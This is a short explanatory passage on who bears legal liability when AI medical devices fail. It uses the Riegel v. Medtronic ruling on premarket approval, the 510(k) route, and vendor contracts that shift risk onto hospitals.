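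Two developers with equal control over their medical devices can face very different legal risks, because liability can also depend on a device's route to market. In 1996 a doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's artery above the maximum pressure on its label, and it burst. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that Riegel and his wife couldn't sue Medtronic under state law over the design or label, because the catheter had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route. The court had earlier allowed such claims over a device with 510(k) clearance, the route most AI devices take.

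If a model fails to flag a patient's sepsis, the patient may find it easier to sue the doctor than the developer. Courts judge whether the doctor gave reasonable care, though the doctor may have had no part in choosing the model or its alert threshold. A vendor with strong bargaining power may also require the hospital, by contract, to cover claims over a model that only the vendor can repair.
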